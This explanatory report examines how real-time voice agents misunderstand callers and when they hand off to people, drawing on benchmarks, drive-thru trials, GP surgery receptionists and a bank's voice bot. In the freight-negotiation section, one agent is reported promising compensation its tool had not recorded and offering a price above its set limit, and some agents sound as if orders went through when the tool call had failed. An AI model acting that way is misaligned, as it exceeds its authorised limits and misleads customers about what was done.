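# When a real-time voice agent should admit confusion and hand off to a human

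## How a voice agent listens and replies, and where understanding fails

A voice agent is a computer program that holds a spoken conversation in real time and can act on it, for example by placing an order or booking an appointment. Businesses now use voice agents to take food orders, answer customer-service lines and place calls. These agents sometimes misunderstand the speaker, and the damage depends largely on what they do next. If an agent detects the problem, it can check with the speaker or pass the conversation to a person, which is called a handoff. If not, it will usually carry on.

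Suppose a caller asks a pizzeria's voice agent for one pizza, half pepperoni and half cheese. The agent replies that it has added a pepperoni pizza and a cheese pizza, then asks for the delivery address. The caller, already thinking about the address, gives it without correcting the order, so the kitchen makes two pizzas.

### Two designs

Developers mostly build these agents in one of two ways. The older design is the cascade, a chain of separate programs. A detector decides when the caller has stopped talking, and speech recognition turns the sound into text. A large language model reads the text, along with its instructions and the conversation so far, and writes a reply. If the caller wants something done, the model also issues a tool call, which is a structured request to an outside system. Here, the request specifies what the restaurant's ordering software should add and how many. Speech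 synthesis then reads the reply aloud.

The pizza order could have failed at more than one of these steps. Speech recognition might have dropped the word "one", and the language model, which works only from the text, could not have recovered it. Or the transcript might have been correct, and the language model interpreted two toppings as two items. The caller hears the same wrong reply either way, but an engineer would have to fix a different part.

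Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* that a team can choose, measure and replace each stage of a cascade separately, though the delays of the stages add up. Uberti and Malkani (2026) note in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that a cascade also loses cues such as tone and pacing.

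The newer design is the speech-to-speech model, a single model that takes in and produces audio. Early versions still waited for a silence before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a "full-duplex" model, which listens and speaks at the same time and decides many times per second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or use a tool. OpenAI's later *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) offers the model for phone calls, including restaurant reservations and food orders. GPT-Live can pass reasoning and tool calls to a separate text model, so the pizza order could go wrong in the voice model, in the text model, or in what one passes to the other. Outsiders cannot inspect the voice model's internal steps.

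### Where the order can go wrong

Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, sorted errors by where they arise, using recordings of 46 people who booked conference rooms by phone through a system called RoomLine. The system could cut the audio in the wrong place or recognise the wrong words, such as "Friday morning" for "Thursday morning". It could also get the words right but have no rule for them, as when it accepted "cancel reservation" but not "erase reservation". Finally, the caller could want something the system had no function for, such as finding out whether a room had windows. Most of the errors came from speech recognition, which got about one word in four wrong. Recognition has improved greatly since then, but errors still arise at each of these points.

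**Deciding that the speaker has finished.** When a caller pauses after "half pepperoni", an agent that answers too soon cuts the caller off and acts on half an order. Waiting too long makes the agent feel slow. To measure both problems, Popoca Moran and colleagues played recorded lines from a Mexican freight carrier to three agents that negotiated prices in Spanish, in 77 calls per agent. Two were cascades, built with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, and the third was GPT-Live. Pipecat waited for 0.2 seconds of silence and split the carrier's lines 513 times, almost once per line, though it rejoined the pieces before answering. LiveKit waited for 0.55 seconds and split only 43 lines, but in 31% of its replies its detector wrongly predicted that the carrier would continue, so it waited 2.5 seconds.

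Full-duplex models have not removed the problem. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) inserted 1.5 seconds of silence into the middle of 30 sentences. GPT-Live handled between 21 and 23 of them correctly (the researchers had to reconstruct part of its timing). The researchers' cascade scored best of seven systems on spoken tasks but second-worst on timing, so a system can answer well and still mistime its answers.

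**Interruptions.** People say "ok" or "mhm" while someone else is talking, usually to show that they are listening. In the freight calls, both cascades stopped talking at nearly every such sound and sometimes treated it as an answer. In one call, the carrier had asked for 18,000 pesos. Pipecat's agent began to offer a lower price, the carrier's recorded "ok" played over it, and the agent registered a deal at 16,500. This happened because the conversation log held the agent's whole planned message, including a closing question about whether the two sides agreed, although the agent had spoken only the beginning. The "ok" came next in the log, so the language model treated it as a yes. The same error occurred in 3 of 15 Pipecat calls and 2 of 15 LiveKit calls that tested interruptions, and in none of GPT-Live's 15. These numbers are small, but the mechanism is clear enough to worry anyone who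 runs a cascade on default settings.

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, the share of words that a system wrongly adds, drops or replaces. A system with a low rate can still mishear the words that matter. Popoca Moran and colleagues found word error rates of 6.0% and 4.9% in the two cascades, but error rates of about 13% on sums of money. GPT-Live did much better, at 1.5% and 2.9%. When the carrier said "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred", speech recognition usually lost the "five hundred", and the language model went on with 18,000. All the recordings came from one speaker, so the exact rates may not carry over to other callers.

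Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) also note in *EVA-Bench* that one wrong character makes a confirmation code useless but hardly changes the word error rate. They ran 12 agents through simulated customer-service calls. Among the seven cascades, accuracy on names, dates and codes had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of tasks completed.

**Accents and noise.** When the same researchers gave the simulated callers a French accent, the cascades' task completion fell by 10 percentage points on average and by 17 in the worst case. The three speech-to-speech models showed no significant loss of accuracy. With both the accent and coffee-shop noise, the cascades lost 19 points and the speech-to-speech models stayed within 5, although noise disrupted their timing. Three models is a small sample, but the difference is in the same direction as in the freight calls. A plausible reason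 is that a cascade's language model gets only the transcript, not the audio.

A voice agent can misunderstand words it heard correctly. These errors are harder to count than mishearings because the transcript looks fine. One indication comes from He and colleagues, who held ten conversations of more than twenty turns in clear synthetic speech and planted questions with a known right answer. In one, the user asks which store to go to without ever having named one. A system that invents a store probably didn't mishear the question. Commercial systems answered 67–88% of the planted questions correctly, and openly available full-duplex models 14–35%.

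A voice agent can understand a request and still fail to carry it out. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis paid people to carry out tasks such as ordering takeout with voice models whose names they could not see. The model they liked best at launch, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed 74.6% of its tasks. *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) notes that some conversations sounded as if the request had gone through when the final tool call had failed. Newer models do better, and the best now completes about 95%. Completion rates are lower on harder tests such as *VAmoS Bench* (2026), where agents completed between 43% and 71% of simulated phone tasks and most failures came after the call had connected.

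Full-duplex models add a risk because they can talk while a tool call is still running. In 61 of its 77 freight calls, GPT-Live promised the carrier non-monetary compensation that the tool had not recorded, compared with 16 for Pipecat and 20 for LiveKit. In one call, GPT-Live offered 24,000 pesos, although the limit was 21,000 and the tool had already rejected the amounts it tried.

### Errors that an agent can and cannot detect

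Research on spoken dialogue distinguishes non-understanding, where the agent reaches no usable interpretation, from misunderstanding, where it accepts a wrong interpretation as correct. In the RoomLine recordings, 17.0% of callers' turns ended in non-understanding and 13.5% in misunderstanding. For non-native speakers, the figures were 25.2% and 22.5%.

Misunderstandings are harder to handle than non-understandings because the agent has to detect them first. Bohus and Rudnicky observe that a system, by definition, detects when it has no interpretation, and it can then at least apologise and ask again. Under a typical rule of the time, which they describe, the system repeats the question after one non-understanding, gives more help after a second, and transfers the caller to a human operator after a third in a row. That rule would not have helped with the pizza order, because the agent had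 an interpretation at every turn and the count of non-understandings stayed at zero. The order became a silent error, which is a mistake that the agent completes without any sign of having detected it.

Language models have probably made this worse. RoomLine had a fixed grammar and could fail to interpret a sentence outside it. A language model will reply fluently to almost any text, including a garbled transcript, so some misunderstandings that used to lead to "Sorry, I didn't catch that" now likely lead to a confident wrong answer.

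The agent can estimate the probability that its interpretation or action is right, which is called a confidence score. The score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the agent is actually right. Suppose an agent gives a score of 80% to each of 100 pizza orders. If about 80 turn out right, it is well calibrated. If only 60 do, it is overconfident, and a rule to double-check anything under 75% would let all 40 wrong orders through.

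The confidence score also has to reflect whether the agent understood the request, not only whether it recognized the words. Speech recognition may give the words "half pepperoni and half cheese" a near-perfect score while the number of pizzas is still unclear.

### How little time there is

Conversation leaves little time for checking. Stivers and colleagues (2009) recorded conversations in ten languages to measure how quickly people answered yes-or-no questions. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, about a fifth of a second, with averages for individual languages ranging from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. The exact figure depends on the method. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* lists other studies that put English at 410 to 480 milliseconds, compared with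 236 in the study by Stivers and colleagues. A later study of 24 languages, described in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of 59 milliseconds.

All of these gaps are shorter than the time it takes to prepare a reply. A speaker needs at least 600 milliseconds to plan a single word, and *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* puts a whole sentence at well over a second. People keep the gaps short by planning their reply while the other person is still talking. An agent that waits for silence before preparing its reply starts later than a person would.

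Voice models are getting faster all the same. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gives these figures for some of the leading models in December 2026:

| Model | Time to first audio (seconds) | Tasks completed with live users |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Live (high reasoning) | 0.39 | 90.8% |
| Phonic 1.1 (high reasoning) | 0.80 | 93.0% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.81 | 94.8% |
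| GPT-Live-1 with Sol as its text model | 1.24 | 90.2% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra as its text model | 1.34 | 88.3% |

Callers should expect to wait longer than this, because Artificial Analysis times the models on spoken reasoning questions, not phone calls. In the freight calls, timed from the listener's end, the typical wait was 2.4 seconds for GPT-Live, 2.6 for Pipecat and 3.1 for LiveKit. OpenAI publishes a figure of 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, and most of the difference was the time the audio took to pass through the network and OpenAI's service. A tool call added about another second in all three agents. An agent can also fill the wait with "let me check on that", so *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) times the first sound, the first tool call and the actual answer separately.

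It is less clear how much accuracy an agent has to give up for speed. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live answers 71% of the reasoning questions correctly at its lowest reasoning setting and 97% at its highest, but the delay rises from 0.96 to 2.99 seconds. The three most accurate cascades that Bogavelli and colleagues tested took more than 5 seconds on turns with a tool call. Gemini 4 Live now answers 98% of the same reasoning questions in 0.39 seconds, so the trade-off seems to be fading for pure reasoning. But checking an order often requires looking something up in a booking system, which still takes time.

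### How people cope, and the agent's four choices

People constantly misunderstand each other and mostly fix it on the spot, which linguists call repair. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in twelve languages and found 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled trouble, or about one every 1.4 minutes. The listener might say "Huh?", ask about one part ("Who?"), or offer a guess for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). People in all twelve languages preferred the most specific form they could manage, and fell back on "Huh?" more often when there was noise. On average, the request and the fix together took no longer than the remark that caused the trouble.

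The speakers were friends and families, and someone ordering a pizza may have less patience. Still, the finding counts against the idea that an agent should avoid questions to sound natural. An agent that never asks for a repair in long calls is behaving less like a human listener and may well be missing things.

People take longer than usual to respond when they need to ask a speaker to repeat or clarify something. Kendrick (2015), in *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, timed 169 of these requests in English and found that they most often came after about 700 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 300 milliseconds for ordinary turns. Listeners seem to use the extra time to work out what they heard, or to let the speaker fix the problem first. An unsure agent could reasonably take a similar pause.

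Once the caller has finished speaking, the agent has four choices. It can proceed and place the order as it understands it, which makes sense when it is very likely to be right or when a mistake is easy to undo. It can confirm its interpretation with the caller ("That's one pizza, half pepperoni and half cheese?"). It can ask a question ("Is that one pizza or two?") if it has no interpretation worth offering or cannot decide between two. Or it can hand off the order to a member of staff.

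## What went wrong at the drive-thru

Taking drive-thru orders is one of the hardest jobs given to voice agents. The microphone picks up engines, weather and the car in the next lane along with the customer's voice. The menu keeps changing, and many customers want something left out or swapped. The one advantage is that employees are a few steps away and can take over an order in seconds.

When a wrong order reaches the customer, up to four things may have gone wrong. The agent may have misheard or misinterpreted the request, failed to detect the error, or failed to correct it when the customer objected, and employees may have failed to take over in time.

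### McDonald's and IBM

McDonald's began with technology from Apprente, a company it bought in 2019. In June 2021 McDonald's chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, said that the system was about 85% accurate at ten Chicago restaurants and that employees took about a fifth of the orders, NBC Bay Area reported. These company figures predate the partnership with IBM, which began in October 2021 and ran at about 100 restaurants, according to Nation's Restaurant News.

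Accuracy does not seem to have improved as the test grew. In 2022 the brokerage BTIG put accuracy in the low 80% range at 24 Illinois restaurants, and Restaurant Dive noted that McDonald's wanted at least 95% before expanding. NACS's *McDonald's Ends AI Experiment at Drive-Thrus—For Now*, citing CNBC, puts it in the low to mid 80s when the test ended in 2024. A system that is 85% accurate gets about one order in seven wrong, compared with one in twenty at 95%.

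The 85% accuracy figure is ambiguous because it may or may not include orders that employees took. Suppose 100 cars order and employees take 20 of the orders. If the figure covers only the system's 80 orders, the system got 12 wrong. If it covers all 100 and the employees made no mistakes, the system got 15 of its 80 wrong, so its own accuracy was 81%.

Customers' videos give a better idea of what went wrong, though not of how often. In one that Fortune (2023) described, a customer objected to a Diet Coke on the order. The system removed it but added nine sweet teas, and the customer drove away. The system had registered the objection, but its correction introduced a bigger error than the one it fixed. Fortune (2024) quoted another customer, who wanted only water and a cup of ice cream and protested about a ketchup packet while the system kept asking questions.

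ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* describes a video in which the system kept adding orders of chicken nuggets while the customers laughed and asked it to stop. For at least a while, the system neither fixed the order nor handed off to a human. "Stop" is about as clear an error signal as a customer can give. The growing order was a second signal, which software could have caught without understanding speech, for example by flagging unusual quantities.

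In other posts, the system picked up orders from nearby cars. The agent may have recognised every word correctly in these cases, so its confidence score for the words could be high, and only a check on who was speaking would catch the problem. Unnamed sources also told CNBC that the system had trouble with accents and dialects. McDonald's declined to comment on accuracy, and IBM called the technology fast and accurate. McDonald's told its franchisees that the system would be off by July 26, 2024.

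Employees could have caught some of these errors, but McDonald's was also trying to get them to step in less. Kempczinski said in 2021 that it had been a challenge to train workers not to jump in and help. A chain has good reason to do this, because the restaurant saves no work when an employee takes an order that the system would have completed correctly (a needless handoff). But employees who have learned to hold back may also fail to step in when the system keeps an order that a person should have taken (a missed handoff).

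### What mystery shoppers found in 2025

Chains choose which figures to publish, so outside tests are more useful. Intouch Insight sends people posing as ordinary customers to restaurants. Its *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) covers 120 visits in June and July to three chains that were trying out voice agents, alongside a main study of 2,145 visits to 13 chains. The study measured the accuracy of the main item, the side, the drink and any special requests.

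The percentages convert to roughly these counts:

| Who took the order | Share of AI visits | Orders | Accuracy | Wrong orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 72% | 86 | 81% | 16 |
| The agent, then an employee | 21% | 25 | 95% | 1 |
| The agent only greeted the customer | 7% | 8 or 9 | not given | not given |
| Main study, for comparison | – | 2,145 | 87% | 279 |

Intouch Insight concludes that employees remain essential for complex orders. That may well be right, but the increase from 81% to 95% is weak evidence for it.

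The second group has only about 25 orders, so one more mistake would lower its accuracy by four points. The jump also depends on leaving out the visits where the agent only greeted the customer. Overall accuracy at the AI locations was 83%, or about 99 orders out of 120. That leaves only about five correct orders among the eight or nine greeting-only visits, even though an employee presumably took them. If those count as employee orders, employees got about 29 of 34 right, or 85%, and most of the gap disappears. These counts could be off by an order or two because the published percentages are rounded.

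The two groups also contain different kinds of orders. Employees mostly took over because the agent could not handle a customization, a question or an item that had run out. Those orders were probably harder than average, which would make the employees' record more impressive. But employees may also be extra careful with orders they take over.

There is also a sorting effect. If someone noticed a mistake while the customer was still ordering, an employee could take over, and the order would then count in the second group. Orders with unnoticed mistakes stayed with the agent.

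Finally, these figures include kitchen mistakes, such as a worker putting the wrong drink in the bag after the agent took the order correctly. The fair comparison for the agent's 81% is therefore the main study's 87% average, which also includes kitchen mistakes. At that average, about 11 of the agent's 86 orders would have been wrong, but about 16 were. Five extra wrong orders could be due to chance, but the company had found a similar gap in an earlier test that January, 83% against 89%, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

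The agents had more obvious trouble understanding customers. At the AI locations, 34% of shoppers had to repeat their order, compared with 22% in the main study. Poor loudspeakers don't explain the difference, because 98% of shoppers at the AI locations found the speaker clear, compared with 93% in the main study.

Customizations accounted for 62% of the incorrect AI orders. People struggle with special requests too. In the main study, requests about ice accounted for 51% of the inaccurate orders.

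Shoppers were nevertheless happier at the AI locations, where 97% were satisfied overall, compared with 91% in the main study. Intouch Insight suggests that customers liked the faster service and the novelty. Satisfied customers are therefore not proof that a chain's agent understood them.

### Why a low intervention rate proves little

Chains and their suppliers often measure an agent's independence by the intervention rate, the share of conversations in which a person steps in. The January test, published in Intouch Insight's *Emerging Experiences* (2025), provides both this rate and order accuracy for three chains. Shoppers made 40 visits to each, and their instructions were to order a main item, a side and a drink and to customize something. Employees stepped in on 26 of the 120 visits. The chains differed widely:

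| Chain | Employee stepped in | Wrong orders | Accuracy | Had to repeat the order | Found it "easy and smooth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 1 of 40 (3%) | 9 of 40 | 78% | 20% | 67% |
| Taco Bell | 12 of 40 (30%) | 3 of 40 | 93% | 20% | 57% |
| Wendy's | 13 of 40 (33%) | 8 of 40 | 80% | 35% | 23% |

The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion shows the drive-thru has entered a new phase* treats the 3% as a sign of mature technology and credits Hi Auto, the company behind the Bojangles agent. The article does not mention accuracy.

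Bojangles had the fewest employee interventions but the most wrong orders. An employee stepped in on only one visit, so at least eight shoppers received a wrong order without anyone taking over. Bojangles shoppers were also the most likely to call the ordering easy and smooth, as one would expect when customers do not learn of a mistake until the food arrives.

An agent that never hands off has an intervention rate of zero, however many orders it gets wrong. A low rate can therefore mean that the agent rarely needs help, or that it rarely gets help when it needs it. A high rate is also ambiguous, because some of the 12 interventions at Taco Bell may have saved an order and others may have been unnecessary.

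The evidence is too weak to call the Bojangles agent the worst of the three. If Bojangles and Taco Bell were equally accurate, a gap at least as wide as nine wrong orders to three would still occur by chance about one time in nine. Bojangles also sells fried chicken, and chicken chains seem to get more orders wrong. In the main study that summer, KFC scored 79% and Popeyes 81%. The Bojangles figures are therefore consistent with either an agent that missed eight handoffs or a good agent with a careless kitchen. To tell which it was, someone would have to compare what the customer said, what the agent entered and what went into the bag.

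The cause is clearer at Wendy's, where more than a third of shoppers had to repeat themselves. The trouble probably began with the voice agent mishearing them. Employees often stepped in, but not enough to raise accuracy to the 89% benchmark.

One shopper commented that the agent had added five salads. The shopper spoke up, and an employee confirmed that the order should have one of each item. The customer caught an error that the agent had missed, and the handoff worked. Another shopper tried to change an item, and the agent kept replying that the change was unavailable until an employee finally answered. That handoff came late, because the agent already had clear signs that it could not help. Of the shoppers who experienced a handoff, 42% blamed a glitch in the AI.

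### Presto's off-site workers

An intervention rate also depends on whose interventions it counts. Presto Automation sold a drive-thru agent called Presto Voice and told investors that the agent's "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), found that Presto had misled investors. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

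The first restaurants with Presto Voice used technology from Hi Auto, which Presto did not adequately disclose. In September 2022 Presto began to install its own version. Speech recognition turned the customer's order into text for a worker at another site, often in the Philippines or India. The worker entered the order into the ordering system, and software read a confirmation back to the customer. The software could not process any order without a worker. In June 2023 Presto began testing a version that could complete some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70% of orders.

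Presto's non-intervention rate counted only interventions by restaurant employees. If off-site workers entered all of 100 orders and restaurant employees stepped in on five, the rate would be 95%, even though humans had intervened in every order. In January 2023, one Presto executive objected that the company was advertising 95% accuracy to investors while the AI was doing "NONE of the work".

The rate was overstated even by Presto's own definition. In December 2023 the company disclosed an average of 85% across the restaurants using its own technology, and said only some of them had reached 95%.

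Restaurant employees still had to step in on about 15% of these orders, even though off-site workers were entering almost all of them. The SEC does not explain why. One plausible reason is that the off-site workers entered orders from the text on their screens. If speech recognition had dropped a word, they would have missed it too, just as the language model in a cascade would. A handoff helps less if the person receives only the faulty transcript.

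The case also bears on the 3% figure for Bojangles, which measures only visible interventions by restaurant employees. According to the SEC, Presto's executives understood in 2021 that human agents supported Hi Auto's technology to some extent. That isn't evidence that Hi Auto used such workers at Bojangles in 2025, but a mystery shopper couldn't tell, because an off-site worker who only types makes no sound in the lane. A chain that wants to know how independent its agent is should ask the supplier whether anyone else intervenes, and how often.

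### The 2026 rollouts

Voice agents seem to have improved in 2026. For Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), shoppers made another 120 visits, this time to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that reportedly used voice agents. The agent took at least part of the order on 92 visits and completed 77 of those orders from beginning to end. It started but did not finish the other 15, or 16%, compared with about 23% in the summer of 2025.

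Order accuracy reached 90.8%, up from 82.5% a year earlier and slightly above the main study's 89.3%. Intouch Insight's summary, *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026), says that locations with voice AI trailed on accuracy in 2025 but led in 2026.

The 90.8% figure matches 109 correct orders out of 120, but no whole number of orders out of 92 gives that percentage. It therefore seems to include the 28 visits on which the agent took no order, so it doesn't measure the agent's accuracy.

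The counts do set a lower limit on the agent's accuracy when it worked alone, though. If 109 orders were right, 11 were wrong. Even if all 11 were among the 77 orders that the agent completed alone, it got 86% of those right, compared with 81% the year before. With so few orders, luck could explain part of the improvement, but the result is encouraging.

The agent still had trouble understanding orders. Nearly three in ten shoppers had to repeat part of their order, and 21.7% found the interaction difficult. One wanted chili instead of fries as the side of a combo meal. The agent apparently kept the default fries, and the shopper received and paid for an extra side. This resembles the pizza order in the previous section. The agent probably heard "chili" but missed that it was a replacement, and it did not detect the error.

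McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025), a text for classroom discussion, reported that Taco Bell had processed more than two million orders with AI, but concluded that, for the moment, only people seemed able to handle the task. By October 2026, however, the chain had voice agents at more than 890 drive-thrus, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026).

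The January 2025 visits suggest why Taco Bell could expand despite its doubts. Its agent needed an employee's help on 12 of 40 orders, but 37 came out right. The agent had trouble understanding orders, but the handoffs seem to have made up for it. This arrangement can work for a restaurant as long as an employee is free to take over. Taco Bell also claims that workers at the AI locations quit less often now that they no longer have to take every order over a headset.

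McDonald's returned to drive-thru AI with a Google-powered system called ArchIQ. By June 2026 it had handled a million transactions at five test locations, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Fired Its AI. Now It's Back With Google's* (2026). The US rollout starts in 2027. McDonald's says the system's voice agent, Archy, is more than 90% accurate, a figure that PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) describes as self-reported and unaudited. That is better than the IBM test, but it could still fall short of the 95% that McDonald's wanted then.

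ArchIQ also weighs each bag before it leaves the window, which should catch a missing burger. It probably won't catch a misunderstanding, because a scale can only compare the bag with the order the agent entered. If Archy enters fries for a customer who asked for chili, a bag with fries will pass. The scale could still help McDonald's identify which mistakes come from the kitchen, which the mystery-shopper studies could not do.

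The burger chain Checkers and Rally's has reported the most direct evidence of fewer handoffs. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) cites company figures that the chain's agent takes 1.1 million orders a month and that orders needing the crew have fallen by half since January. The agent can also switch between English and Spanish within an order, which may spare the crew some interventions. The chain plans to have it at more than 360 drive-thrus by the end of March 2027.

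Halving the share of orders that need an employee could mean a fall from 40% to 20%, or from 4% to 2%. At the chain's current volume, employees would still have to help with 220,000 orders a month in the first case and 22,000 in the second.

It also matters why crew interventions fell. If the agent got better at understanding customers, wrong orders should have become rarer or at least no more common. But interventions would also fall if the chain set the agent to keep trying for longer, or trained its crews to hold back as McDonald's did, and then wrong orders might have increased. A count of crew interventions would also leave out any off-site workers, as Presto's did. Accuracy figures for the same months and a count of everyone who worked on an order would resolve most of this uncertainty.

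## What went wrong on phone lines and in assistants that make calls

At a drive-thru, an employee with a headset may hear an order going wrong and take over, but usually no employee is listening to a phone call. The caller reaches a person only if the agent transfers the call. If it doesn't, the caller can do little except repeat the request or hang up. Businesses rarely publish recordings of these calls, and most accounts come from one side.

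### The caller who kept correcting the agent

A real case resembles the half-and-half pizza order described earlier, except that the caller noticed the mistake. *Who's taking your fast food order?* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Alex Susskind, a Cornell University professor who studies restaurant operations, phoned a local pizzeria to order one large pizza, half pepperoni and half plain cheese. The AI phone assistant kept treating the order as two pizzas, even though he corrected it repeatedly. He found no easy way to reach a person and eventually went to the restaurant. Employees there blamed a bug, which the restaurant later fixed.

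The agent may have misheard or misinterpreted the order at first. Its failure to correct the mistake is more serious, because a customer who objects several times gives strong evidence that the order is wrong. Either the agent did not use that evidence, or it understood the correction and could not act on it. "A bug" could describe either problem. The ordering software might, for example, have had no entry for a pizza with two different halves and turned every attempt into two items. In that case, rephrasing would not have helped, and only an employee could have entered the order.

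A rule that transferred callers to a human after repeated corrections to the same item would have helped Susskind, but counting non-understandings would not have. Software can count corrections without working out who is right.

This is one customer's story, so it doesn't show how common such calls are, but it suggests why a restaurant might underestimate their number. The employees heard about the problem from a customer who came in person. If Susskind had ordered from a competitor instead, the pizzeria would have had only a record of a call that ended without an order.

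### The AI receptionist at the doctor's office

At some GP surgeries (family doctors' practices) in Britain, a voice agent called Emma answers the phone. According to *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by the local patient watchdog Healthwatch Doncaster, Emma and similar systems ask why the patient is calling, collect details such as name and date of birth, and send the surgery a written request. A member of staff reads the request and decides what to do. Staff can therefore catch a mistake before anyone acts on it, but the patient has to get through the questions first.

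*AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses* (Corbeels, 2026) reports that a 71-year-old woman who had had a stroke tried five times to book an appointment but could not. The stroke had left her speech fragmented and affected her right side, according to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea after a patient revealed her*. She could grip the phone with only one hand and so relied on speakerphone, but Emma, the surgery's AI receptionist, asked her not to use it. She moved to another practice, and the surgery, in South Yorkshire, has since withdrawn Emma.

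The withdrawal is well documented, but the details of the calls come from the patient, and the order of events doesn't prove that her case caused the withdrawal. Emma's developer, QuantumLoopAI, says that it trains the agent on a wide range of accents, that callers can ask for a human at any time, and that over 90% of patients say the service has improved. Even if that figure is right, the patients Emma can't understand could all be among the rest.

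The trouble probably began with speech recognition, which is often less accurate on impaired speech. But the request about the speakerphone suggests that the system had detected a problem and attributed it to the sound quality. If so, this was largely a non-understanding, the easier kind of error to detect. The repair failed because the system asked for something the patient could not do, and no successful handoff followed.

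Another patient told Healthwatch Doncaster that she had called four times and could not get her answers understood. An agent that counts failures only within a call will treat a fifth call like the first. A surgery could avoid this by linking calls from the same number and sending the next one to a receptionist.

Even if callers can ask for staff at any time, as the developer states, they may still get stuck. Suppliers told Healthwatch Doncaster that each surgery can set how many times a caller must ask before reaching a person. A surgery can also choose phrases that trigger an immediate transfer, and keep a list of phone numbers that the agent never answers. Putting the stroke patient's number on such a list would have spared her all five calls. Healthwatch Doncaster found that almost no patients knew the list existed, and that some surgeries accepted requests to join it only by email or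 online form.

Accents caused the most complaints. Landymore (2026), in *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor Because AI "Receptionists" Can't Understanding*, quotes a patient who hung up and did not try to book an appointment. When agents failed to understand a word, they asked callers to spell it, sometimes with the phonetic alphabet. Healthwatch Doncaster accepts that there is a safety reason to ask, since a misheard medicine name could lead to the wrong drug. But few people can spell the name of their own medication, and agents most often ask this of people with strong accents or uncommon names.

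One patient in serious pain called because the surgery's app had offered an appointment a week away. The agent kept repeating itself and could not understand her. After she explained her symptoms, it told her to go to the hospital's emergency department, and she hung up in tears. Healthwatch Doncaster notes that the surgery's reports count this call as answered. The call would also raise the surgery's containment rate, the share of calls that end without reaching a person, whether or not the caller got help.

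Some of these patients then turned up at the surgery. Staff told Healthwatch Doncaster that the phones went quiet while the front desk got busier. A manager who looked only at the phone figures could conclude that the agent had reduced demand, when it had moved it to the front desk.

None of this gives a failure rate, because people mostly contact a watchdog when something has gone wrong. Results varied between surgeries. One in Sheffield switched its system off, while one in Barnsley kept its own despite early trouble with accents and staff morale, and its manager said she would do it again. Younger patients in particular often preferred the agent to waiting in a queue. Healthwatch Doncaster attributes much of the difference between surgeries to whether someone there regularly reviewed the agent's mistakes and asked for changes. It says this is realistically a full-time job.

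### When a transfer only moves the queue

The Gordon House surgery in West London also gave up on Emma, for partly different reasons. Its receptionists were handling 350 to 400 calls a day, and five of its six recent recruits had left. Cellan-Jones reports in *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!* that the agent at first ended the 8 a.m. rush by answering every call immediately.

The receptionists then found problems in the written requests. In one, the agent had written the patient's name, Peter, as "Pizza", a recognition error that a reader can easily spot. In another, the agent correctly recorded that a patient wanted medication but had not asked which one, so a receptionist had to take over after the call and contact the patient to complete the request.

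Patients also learned how to force a transfer, and the phone queues returned. This was better for callers because the handoff worked, but the surgery had adopted Emma because it was short of receptionists, and every transfer needed one. It decided to end the contract at two months' notice. This happened even though the surgery had consulted other practices and set up a trial phone number beforehand. A trial line can show whether the agent records answers correctly, but it is less likely to show how many patients will refuse to talk to it.

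### What the Commonwealth Bank case shows

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia is the best-known example of a company that expected too much from a voice agent. In July 2025 the bank announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a "voice bot". It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*.

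The Finance Sector Union, which represents the employees, disputed this, claiming in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. The bank told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant.

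So the bank admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed, but it did not say that the bot had misunderstood callers. ITPro went further than the bank, reporting that the bot failed to deliver the predicted reduction in calls. That may be true, but the bank and the union could also both have been right about the calls.

Suppose employees took 50,000 calls a week before the company introduced the bot. Customers now make 53,000 calls a week and the bot completes 2,000 of them, so employees take 51,000, which is 1,000 more than before.

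The bot may also have caused some of the increase. If 1,000 of those 2,000 callers did not get what they needed and phoned again the next day, the real saving would be half as large. To find out, the bank would have to compare how often people called again about the same problem after speaking to the bot and after speaking to an employee. Neither side's public statements include such a comparison.

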